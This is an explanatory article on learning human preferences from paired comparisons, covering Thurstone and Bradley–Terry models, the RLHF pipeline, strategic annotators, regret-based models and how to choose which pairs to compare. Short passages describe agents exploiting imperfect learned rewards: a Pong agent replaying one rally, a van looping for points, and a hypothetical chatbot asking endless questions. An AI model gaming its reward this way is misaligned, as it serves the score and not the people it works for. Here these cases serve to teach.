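# Learning Human Preferences from Paired Comparisons, with Honest and Strategic Teachers

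## What a paired comparison can tell a machine

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses people's choices to infer what they want. In the most common version, a person looks at two items, such as two answers to the same question, and says which is better. This judgement is called a paired comparison. The system uses many comparisons to infer a reward for each item, a number meant to reflect how much a person wants it, and then learns to produce items with high rewards. The people whose choices the system learns from are its teachers, and teachers recruited by a company to label data are called annotators. Chatbot developers use a form of preference learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant.

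The statistics behind the method are about a century old and come from psychology and chess. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, also applies, because teachers who know that their answers train a machine can choose those answers to influence what it learns.

### Why people compare, and what a comparison leaves out

A developer could ask people for scores instead of comparisons. Scores can show how much better one answer is than another, but people use the scale differently, so one annotator's six may be another's eight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of ratings. A developer could also have the machine copy people doing the task. That works only where good demonstrations exist, and the machine struggles to outdo the person it copies, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement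 Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons require less skill than demonstrations. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it.

Paired comparisons are easy to make, but each one records very little. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A gives a working method in three lines. Answer B gives the same method in a page. Answer C recommends bleach, which will ruin the carpet. An annotator who sees A and B picks A, and the machine receives only "A over B".

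A paired comparison records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not how strongly or why. Suppose the annotator prefers answer A to answer B, which would only waste a minute of the user's time on reading. The machine would receive the same kind of label if the annotator had preferred A to answer C, which would ruin the user's carpet. The annotator may have chosen A for its brevity, for its tone, or because it was on the left. If the machine learns to favor brevity, it will also give short answers to questions that need a page. The comparison of A and B also gives no information about C, which the annotator never saw, or about whether A is any good, since A may only be the better of two bad answers.

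Some interfaces collect more than a binary choice. Annotators for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such grades to a winner and a loser before training, which keeps much of the extra detail out of the learned reward.

### From handwriting specimens to video clips

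Repeating a comparison recovers part of the information that a single answer loses about the strength of a preference. The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. When people compare things like lifted weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting, the same observer often gives a different answer about the same pair on another occasion. Thurstone used this inconsistency to infer how far apart the two items are on the observer's scale. A specimen seems a little better to the observer on some days and a little worse on others, so two specimens of nearly equal quality often change places, while two of very different quality hardly ever do. Two specimens are close together on a judge's scale if the judge prefers one of them in 55 trials out of 100, and far apart if the judge prefers it in 99.

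Thurstone's scale has no natural zero or unit, so he used one specimen to set both. Rewards that a machine infers from comparisons also lack a natural zero and unit, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in terms of its distance from other rewards on the same scale.

How often a person picks an option is an imperfect guide to how strongly they prefer it. Almost everyone offered ten pounds or nine will take the ten every time, even though the difference is only one pound. Thurstone's theory fits cases where the judge hesitates, and in it hesitation means that the judge values the two options nearly equally.

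Thurstone's law describes one observer who judges each pair many times. To pool single judgements from many people, he had to assume that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. This difficulty matters more now because developers who pool the answers of hundreds of annotators make much the same assumption, usually without saying so.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to a similar model from chess, in a 1929 paper (some historians date it to 1928) translated into English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. If every player meets every other equally often, counting wins is enough to rank them. Zermelo wanted to rank players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. He gave each player an unknown strength, set the chance of a win at the player's strength divided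 by the sum of both players' strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924.

According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field lay mostly dormant for 25 years after Zermelo, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952 without citing him. The model has carried their names since. Zermelo's problem was ranking chess players, which Stanford's online textbook on preference learning mistakenly attributes to Bradley and Terry. Bradley worked at an agricultural research station in Virginia and wrote about taste testing, and the passage of the 1952 paper quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* is about comparing "experimental treatments".

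In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing A over B should stay the same whatever other options are on offer. This principle, from which the Bradley–Terry model follows, is a strong claim about people, and it lets a machine extend what it learned from pairs to longer lists. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model differ in their link function, the rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preferring one item. Thurstone's uses the bell curve, and Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that the two usually give very similar results once fitted to data, so the choice seldom matters much in practice.

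All these methods ranked things that already existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to produce new behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. Christiano and colleagues hid that rule from the agent. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and said which was better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network fitted to these choices then supplied the reward.

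On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agent close to the performance of agents that received the true reward. The seven Atari video games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never learned to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than an agent trained in the same way on the real score, because the annotators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this task as simple to judge and hard to specify. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, so this result shows less about untrained teachers than the other tasks do.

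People often cite the study for the claim that comparisons work better than scores. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but this is an impression from running the project that they did not measure. They did measure how well the agent learned from a simulated teacher who never errs. On the robot tasks, the agent learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that the network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

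### The steps from a choice to a trained model

Builders of language models applied the same general method to text. They start with a model trained on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. This model is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs by assigning each one a probability. When asked about the carpet, it might produce A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and annotators compare them. When several annotators have judged the same answers, somebody has to combine their verdicts, a step that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists separately and most summaries skip. The developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They adjust it until the answers that people preferred score higher. The reward model can then grade answers that no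 person has looked at. Finally, the developers adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable, which raises the probability of A and lowers that of B and C.

During this last step, developers penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The Atari game Pong shows why some restraint is necessary. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played the same rally over and over. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the agent pursued that part into situations that no annotator had judged. The researchers addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. Developers can combine this method with the penalty,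 which keeps the model near the kind of answer that the annotators saw.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states the standard assumption that every answer to every prompt has a single true reward, fixed but unknown, and that the comparisons are noisy evidence of it. Some newer methods adjust the policy directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, is derived from the same assumption of a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, acknowledges that the preferences may be "noisy and potentially heterogeneous", but the standard procedure still produces one reward scale. If two annotators want different things, it is not obvious whose preferences that scale would represent.

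### What human comparisons are still for

Human choices no longer supply most of the training signal for language models. A program can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes three sources of reward. Fixed rules reward outputs that a program can check, and another model grades answers when a reference answer exists. For open-ended requests with no reference answer, the developers trained a reward model on human preference data to improve helpfulness, engagement and style. Lambert also says that preferences are used where there is no correct answer.

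Even there, the human choices may be second-hand. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback for which nobody labelled any new data. Its developers took prompts from a public collection of human comparisons, ignored the human verdicts that came with them, and used an existing open reward model for all the grading, so any human judgement in this stage reached the new model only through that reward model.

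New comparisons are still worth collecting for questions of social judgement. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) studies what an AI agent may properly disclose. Two to six annotators assessed a pair of responses to each training prompt, and the researchers turned these assessments into a reward in two ways. In the first, a language model graded new responses to a prompt using the annotators' assessments for that prompt. In the second, a reward model was trained on all the annotations and then graded new responses without access to the annotations.

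Human comparisons are also used to test a model after training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people compared answers from a model before and after training without knowing which was which. By majority verdict, the trained model won 50.7 per cent of the comparisons, lost 8.7 per cent and tied the rest. When four language models judged by majority instead, it won 63.3 per cent and lost 13.3 per cent, with far fewer ties. The human test was small and used non-experts, and the paper offers it only as a check on the direction of the result. Such testing has also become a business. Lambert reports that in 2026 Arena, which grew out of a public website where visitors compare chatbots, had revenue running at about $100 million a year, some eight months after it began selling such tests to businesses.

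These reports show what some developers do, mostly those who make open models. The largest companies publish little about how they collect preferences, and Lambert calls collection the most opaque part of the process.

### Three games

A shared thermostat is enough to explain the few terms game theory needs. Ana and Ben live together. Ana wants the room at 19 degrees, and Ben wants it at 21. Each types in a temperature, and the thermostat sets the room to the average. Each can enter the temperature they want or exaggerate by two degrees, so Ana enters 19 or 17 and Ben enters 21 or 23.

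Ana and Ben are the players. A player's payoff measures how well things turn out for that player. Here it is minus the difference, in degrees, between the room's temperature and the temperature the player wants. Each cell gives the room's temperature, then Ana's payoff, then Ben's.

| | Ben enters 21 | Ben enters 23 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana enters 19** | 20°: −1, −1 | 21°: −2, 0 |
| **Ana enters 17** | 19°: 0, −2 | 20°: −1, −1 |

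A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If Ben enters 21, Ana's best response is 17, which gives her the temperature she wants. If Ben enters 23, her best response is still 17, because 19 would leave her two degrees too warm. Ben's position mirrors hers, so his best response is always 23. When Ana enters 17 and Ben enters 23, neither can gain by changing only their own entry. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

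The room ends up at 20 degrees, just as it would have if both had been honest. But someone who took their entries as sincere would think Ana and Ben wanted temperatures six degrees apart, when the real difference is two. That mistake matters for a machine whose whole purpose is to learn what people want, though it hardly matters for a thermostat.

Preference learning gives rise to three different games, and they differ in who the players are and what they are after.

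The teacher and the learner may share a goal. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward. In their version, the human can act only by stating preferences. The teacher has no motive to deceive, but she may still do better by choosing her answers for what the machine will conclude from them. An annotator who finds the long answer B slightly better for the carpet question might pick A to teach the machine that short answers are usually best. This helps if the machine interprets her choice as teaching, but if it treats the choice as a plain report, it wrongly concludes that she finds A better than B.

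In another game, the players are policies. Each policy produces an answer, a person compares the answers, and a policy's payoff is the probability that the person prefers its answer. The person only judges and receives no payoff. The developer sets up the game to compute its equilibrium and uses the equilibrium policy as the finished product, so no contest need take place outside the computer. Kaufmann and colleagues list this approach among the theoretical work on the subject, under the name Nash learning from human feedback.

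The thermostat belongs to the remaining kind of game, in which the players are teachers who want different things from one system. Each teacher's payoff depends on how the trained system behaves, so each has a reason to misreport if doing so moves the result in their favor. An equilibrium of this game predicts what self-interested teachers will do, which may not be what the developer wants. The developer can, however, change the rule that turns answers into a reward. The aim of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, is to find ones under which honesty is a best response. According to the Stanford textbook, theorems about voting limit what any rule for combining preferences can achieve, and aligning private incentives with a common goal has drawbacks.

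## Choosing a model of how a person answers

When annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the difference in reward this implies depends on the developer's model of how people answer. Most candidate models assume that a person has a true reward for each item but perceives it with some error.

### True reward plus noise

In Thurstone's model, the two answers have true rewards a and b. Each time a person reads an answer, they form an impression of it equal to its true reward plus a random error, and they choose the answer that made the better impression. In the simplest version, known as Case V, the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance.

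Give each error a variance of 1. The difference between the two impressions then also follows a bell curve, centred on a − b, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of √2. The person chooses A whenever this difference is above zero, so

P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / √2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a reward gap of 1, this gives Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

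The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same account with a different error. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided curve that describes the largest of many random values. If the errors are Gumbel, the impression of A falls below a level x with probability exp(−p × exp(−x)), where p = exp(a). For B, put q = exp(b) in place of p. Now replace each impression x with the number exp(−x), so that a better impression becomes a smaller number. These numbers behave like the ringing times of two alarm clocks that go off at random, A's at an average rate of p per minute and B's at a rate of q. The person chooses the answer whose clock rings first. Adding up, over all times t, the chance that A's clock rings at t while B's is still silent gives

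P(A over B) = ∫ p exp(−pt) exp(−qt) dt = p / (p + q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

For a reward gap of 1, this is 0.73.

Hamilton and colleagues trace a psychological reason for the two curves to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. The error in an impression is close to normal if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, and often follows a Gumbel distribution if the strongest stimulus decides the impression.

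The difference between 0.76 and 0.73 comes mostly from the size of the errors. The Gumbel error used here has a variance of about 1.64, compared with 1 for Thurstone's error, so it makes choices noisier. If a developer enlarges the normal errors until both models give 0.73 for a gap of 1, the models differ noticeably only when one answer is much better than the other. For a gap of 4, people choose the worse answer about 18 times in 1,000 under Bradley–Terry and about 7 times in 1,000 under Thurstone. A developer would need thousands of comparisons between such pairs to notice this difference, and a few careless clicks could hide it.

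Both models assume that errors are equally large for every item, and this matters more. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which people prefer B to A in 71 per cent of trials and C to B in 71 per cent, yet the gap between B and C is only two thirds of the gap between A and B. This can happen when impressions of A vary more than those of B, and impressions of B more than those of C. A developer who assumed equal errors would wrongly conclude that the two gaps were the same. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* sets out a way to estimate each item's spread and a criterion for deciding whether Case V is good enough for a given set of data.

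### Luce's axiom and the two buses

Luce's choice axiom leads to the Bradley–Terry model without any assumption about noise. Suppose people who see all three carpet answers choose A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. The odds of A against B are 2 to 1. Under the axiom, they stay at 2 to 1 when C is removed, so people choose A over B with probability 2/3. More generally, each item has a fixed weight, and the probability that people choose it is its weight divided by the total weight of the items on offer. For two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weight equal to exp(reward).

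So the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, then under this model they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. For 100 items, 99 numbers therefore determine the probabilities for all 4,950 pairs. With so few numbers to estimate, a machine can learn from few comparisons, but the model also rules out some preferences that people may have. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of rewards can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Thurstone's Case V has the same limit.

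Economists know a version of Luce's principle without probabilities as independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard objection to the principle, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. The commuter does not care about colour, so the two buses are equally likely choices. Under the principle, the odds between the car and the red bus also stay even, so each of the three options must have a probability of one third. Adding the blue bus would therefore cut the commuter's driving from a half to a third of trips, but a real commuter would presumably drive as often as before and split the remaining trips between the buses.

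The mistake is to treat the noise in the commuter's judgments of the two buses as independent. Whatever puts them off the red bus on a wet Monday also puts them off the blue one. Thurstone's general model can represent this case because it allows correlated noise, but it has more unknowns to estimate.

Paired comparisons between the car and the two buses would not reveal the problem, because all three pairs are even and Bradley–Terry fits them perfectly with three equal rewards. The prediction fails only when someone extends it to a choice among all three. Pairs do reveal the problem when near-copies differ slightly in quality. Suppose annotators split evenly between answer A and answer B, which has a quite different style, and 99 in 100 prefer A to a copy of A with one typing error. Multiplying the odds gives the Bradley–Terry prediction that 99 in 100 will also prefer B to the faulty copy,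 but the typing error would probably change far fewer annotators' choices than that. The model is therefore least reliable when a set of answers includes near-copies, as often happens when one language model gives several answers to the same prompt.

### Ties and rankings

The basic models don't allow ties, although many interfaces do. Fang and colleagues list two classic extensions. In the Rao–Kupper model, a person declares a tie when the two impressions differ by less than some threshold. With a reward gap of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, people choose A 62 per cent of the time and B 18 per cent, and call the rest ties. The Davidson model gives a tie a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' weights, so ties are most common when those weights are equal.

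The difference matters if a developer discards ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining choices still follow Bradley–Terry with the correct gap of 1. Under Rao–Kupper, A wins 77 per cent of the remaining choices, so the developer estimates a gap of 1.2.

A tie also differs from a refusal to compare. An annotator may find one answer safer and the other more useful, and be unwilling to trade safety against usefulness. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose a Bradley–Terry-style model that allows the answer "incomparable" and infers several rewards at once. They also show that, with several objectives, no model meeting their requirements keeps the fitting problem convex in the reward differences. Without convexity, a fitting procedure can settle on a suboptimal solution.

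For rankings, the usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what is left, and so on. If A, B and C have weights of 6, 3 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. Adding an independent Gumbel error to each reward and sorting the results gives the same probabilities.

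Plackett–Luce relies on Luce's axiom at every step, so near-copies cause the same problem as before. It also suits people who build a ranking from the top down. Someone who used the same kind of rule to repeatedly eliminate the worst remaining answer would produce rankings with different probabilities.

### How sharply rewards decide choices

Some people choose more consistently than others. A parameter called choice sharpness, η, adds this to the Bradley–Terry model:

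P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(a − b))).

At η = 0, people answer at random. For a reward gap of 1, they choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time when η is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when η is 3. As η grows without limit, the chance that they choose the better answer approaches 100 per cent.

Comparisons cannot separate η from the scale of the rewards, because the formula contains only their product. A gap of 1 with η = 3 predicts the same choices as a gap of 3 with η = 1, so collecting more comparisons from the same annotator does not help. The developer can infer from comparisons that one annotator has a higher η than another only by assuming that both have the same rewards.

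Developers usually set η to 1 and let the scale of the rewards adjust to fit the data. The scale doesn't affect which answer has the highest reward, but it matters when developers weigh the reward against a quantity with its own scale, such as a KL penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the penalty's weight β, so a developer who copies β from another project may get a much stronger or weaker penalty than intended.

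### Judging a stretch of behaviour

When people compare clips of a robot or a game, the model also has to specify which feature of a clip they judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip, and most later work has done the same. The difference in partial return then replaces a − b in the Bradley–Terry formula.

An alternative comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Define the value of a position as the total reward that an agent would collect from there on if it acted as well as possible. When actions have predictable results,

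regret = value at the start − (rewards in the clip + value at the end).

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step and is five steps from its destination, so its position has a value of −5. In one clip, the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away.

| | Rewards in the clip | Value at the start | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
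| **Two steps towards** | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| **Two steps away** | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial return model predicts that people will split evenly. The regret model, which uses the difference in regret in the logistic formula, predicts that 98 per cent will prefer the van that drives towards its destination.

The two models can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe a car that speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher partial return, because only the second has received a penalty so far, but the second has the lower regret.

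The regret model, however, assumes that a person can recognise good behaviour, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. When luck plays a part, the full version of the model compares each action with the best one available before the outcome is known. A winning lottery ticket therefore still counts as a bad purchase, and people may not judge it that way. *SP3O* (2026) compromises between the two models by taking some account of what a clip leads to but dropping some of the assumptions behind regret.

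Partial return and regret give the same predictions if two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no luck. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids having to choose between them by comparing complete runs instead of short clips. However, comparing whole runs makes it harder for the learner to work out which moments were good or bad.

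### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each step cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. The participants played several rounds, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had taught the participants the rewards, the researchers could calculate what each model predicted.

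Of 143 participants, the researchers removed 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. The researchers scored each model by its average prediction error (lower is better) on preferences not used to fit it. Regret did better than partial return, scoring 0.573 against 0.620, while guessing evenly scored 0.693. Regret typically gave a probability of about 56 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 54 per cent for partial return, so both models left much of the behaviour unexplained.

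A more flexible model, with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula, scored 0.548. With the weight on the rewards in the clip set to 1, its weights were 0.94 for the value at the end and −0.53 for the value at the start. The regret model uses 1 and −1, and the partial return model uses zero for both. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as the regret model assumes, but accounted for where it had started only about half as much. The researchers also tried assuming that people answer at random a fixed share of the time, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a share of 10 per cent, but this did not improve any of the models.

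The result comes from one simple game and a heavily filtered group, and the researchers chose many of the pairs because the models disagreed on them. It is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, but weaker evidence that regret correctly describes how they answer.

The choice of model also affected how well a machine learned to drive. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 human comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with sets of about 18 to 90. The partial return model did this well only after the researchers collected extra comparisons, including some between clips that ended at different times. With the original data alone, it led to driving worse than random moves.

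### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it would reveal which behaviour is best, even if they don't determine the exact rewards. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Every clip of the best possible behaviour has zero regret and every other clip has more, so the comparisons rank exactly the best clips at the top, and those clips show which actions are best in each position.

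Partial return can fail this test. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a teacher who judges by partial return and never errs prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, so the learner cannot work out from the comparisons whether to gamble. A teacher who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in clips where it loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

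People's errors would help a learner that uses the partial return model here, because the frequency of each choice gives information about the size of the rewards, as it did for Thurstone's specimens. But the learner would then depend on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes.

Even with noisy choices, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. Such choices therefore can't distinguish the van's reward of −1 per step, which should make it hurry to its destination, from a reward of +1, which should make it stay on the road for ever. The problem disappears if every run has the same length, which may be partly why researchers so often design tasks that way. Under partial return, choices between single-step clips also give no information about how much less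 a person values later rewards than immediate ones.

These proofs apply to teachers who follow a model exactly. Real people do not, though a developer could try to train them to, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores. The same paper acknowledges that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with. To calculate regret, the learner must find the best possible behaviour under a reward it is still revising.

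### Mistaking regret for reward

Developers who assume partial return may therefore be training on choices that people made by something closer to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the machine then learns an estimate of each action's optimal advantage. This is zero for the best available action and negative for any other, by the amount of total reward lost by taking that action. For the delivery van, a step towards the destination gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

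If the estimate is exact, the mistake does not harm the final behaviour, because an agent that maximises the total of these numbers chooses the same actions as one that maximises the true reward. The agent also learns faster, because it can tell from each number immediately whether an action was good. This may explain why partial return has worked well in practice despite describing people poorly.

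Real estimates contain errors, and comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step's score. Suppose the constant is 1.1, so that a step towards the destination scores 1.1 and a step away scores −0.9. The van then gains 0.2 each time it drives one step forward and one step back, and it can repeat this for ever without arriving. If every such loop loses points, the agent tries to end the task even when it should continue.

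Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing agents that treated the estimates as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best loop gained or lost points. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it, while taking the highest-scoring action at each step avoids it.

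Language model developers usually treat each reply as a separate task and train the model to give the reply with the highest score, without adding up scores over a conversation. If annotators judge replies by regret, this is the right way to use the scores learned from them. Adding up the scores over many turns would be risky. For example, when a user asks how to remove a carpet stain, an annotator might prefer a reply that asks what kind of carpet it is, because the question leads to better advice. If each such question earned a positive score, a model trained to maximize the total could learn to keep asking questions and never explain how to remove the stain.

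## Deciding which pairs to ask about and how to ask

After choosing a model of how people answer, a developer still has to decide which questions to ask. Some sets of questions cannot determine the rewards, no matter how many people answer them, and others waste most of the annotators' time.

### Comparisons as a network

Comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that somebody has compared. If annotators compare the carpet answers A, B and C with one another, and three other answers, D, E and F, with one another, but never compare answers across the two groups, the graph has two disconnected parts. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the rewards of D, E and F doesn't change the predictions for any pair the annotators compared. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether D is better than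 A. Comparing C with D would connect the groups and put all six answers on one scale.

Even in a connected network, the best-fitting rewards can be infinite. If item A wins every comparison, raising its reward always improves the fit. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that finite estimates exist only if, however one splits the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

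A developer can connect a large set of items by comparing only a small fraction of the possible pairs. If pairs are drawn at random, the network is likely to become connected once each item has been compared with roughly log n others, where n is the number of items and the logarithm is natural. For 1,000 answers, that is about seven comparisons per answer, or about 3,450 of the 499,500 possible pairs.

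Data for language models usually form many separate networks of comparisons, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model scores all the answers on one scale, since the same neural network grades every prompt, but the comparisons do not determine how scores for different prompts relate. The model would fit the data equally well if every score for the carpet prompt were 5 points higher. This ambiguity does little harm when the policy only has to choose among answers to one prompt, but it could mislead a developer who used the scores to find the prompts that the model handles worst.

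### The information in one answer

Let d be the difference in reward between two items, and p the Bradley–Terry probability that a person chooses the first. Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down d. It is the average squared slope of the answer's log-probability as d changes. If the person chooses the first item, the log-probability is log p and its slope is 1 − p. If they choose the second, it is log(1 − p) and the slope is −p. Weighting each squared slope by the probability of that answer gives

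p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For an evenly matched pair, p is 0.5 and the information, p(1 − p), is at its maximum of 0.25. When people choose one item 95 per cent of the time, the information is 0.0475, so annotators must judge such a pair about five times to match the information from one judgement of an even pair. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). A hundred comparisons give a standard error of 0.20 for the even pair and 0.46 for the lopsided one.

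The same formula shows why sparse connections cause large errors. Suppose a single evenly matched pair joins two large groups of answers, and annotators compare that pair ten times. The standard error of the gap between the groups is then 0.63, and more comparisons within either group will not reduce it. Errors also build up along a chain. If ten such links separate two answers, the standard error of the gap between them is 2.

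### When near-ties are poor questions

By this formula, a developer should ask mostly about near-ties, provided that people answer them as carefully as any other question. If an annotator who sees little difference guesses in a share g of cases, the information in an even pair falls to 0.25 × (1 − g)², which is 0.0625 at g = 0.5. Once g exceeds about 56 per cent, the near-tie gives less information than the 95 per cent pair answered with care. Habits do more damage than guesses, because collecting more answers does not average them out. For example, an annotator who can't separate two answers on quality may pick the longer one every time.

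Robotics researchers ran into a version of this problem. In a method called volume removal, a robot picks the question whose answer should rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out that this can produce pairs that the person finds equally good or equally bad, and so hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes choosing questions by information gain instead:

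information gain = the machine's uncertainty about the answer − the person's expected uncertainty when answering.

The best questions are ones where the machine cannot predict the answer but the person is sure of it. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to a user wanting brevity or detail. If it asks the user to compare answer A with a copy that differs by one word, its prediction is 50–50, but any user would also be equally likely to choose either. The machine's uncertainty and the user's are both 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If it instead asks about the short answer A and a long answer B, its prediction is again 50–50, but a user who wants brevity would choose A 95 per cent of the time, and one who wants detail would choose B as often. Each user's own uncertainty is then 0.29 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. A rule based only on the machine's predicted p would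 rate the two questions equally.

### Random pairs, adaptive selection and Swiss tournaments

Developers usually choose pairs at random, which lets them prepare the questions in advance and send them to hundreds of annotators at once. Adaptive methods use earlier answers to choose later questions, so somebody has to process each batch of answers before sending out the next questions.

In adaptive Bayesian selection, the machine keeps a probability distribution over the possible rewards and updates it after each answer. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using that distribution in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, which they intended to apply to marking school essays. Entropy selection asks about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Knowledge-gradient selection asks about the pair whose answer is expected to improve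 the ranking most, by some chosen measure, after weighting each possible answer by its probability. In simulations, entropy selection recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, a knowledge-gradient rule designed to separate the items' estimated rewards did better. This result is consistent with the worry about near-ties, but because the judges were simulated, it cannot show how people's attention fails.

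Choosing pairs based on earlier answers also makes the comparisons depend on one another, which can bias the estimates. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing in educational assessment inflates the usual measure of reliability. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true rewards requires every pair to keep receiving some share of the questions, so they occasionally choose a pair at random.

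Swiss pairing is simpler and comes from chess, where players meet opponents with similar scores. *SABER-Math* (2026) describes a version for 150 documents, with a language model as the judge. The first round is random. Each later round starts with the document that has the fewest wins, pairs it with the closest-scoring document it has not yet met, and works upwards. As scores separate, the pairs become more evenly matched and p(1 − p) rises.

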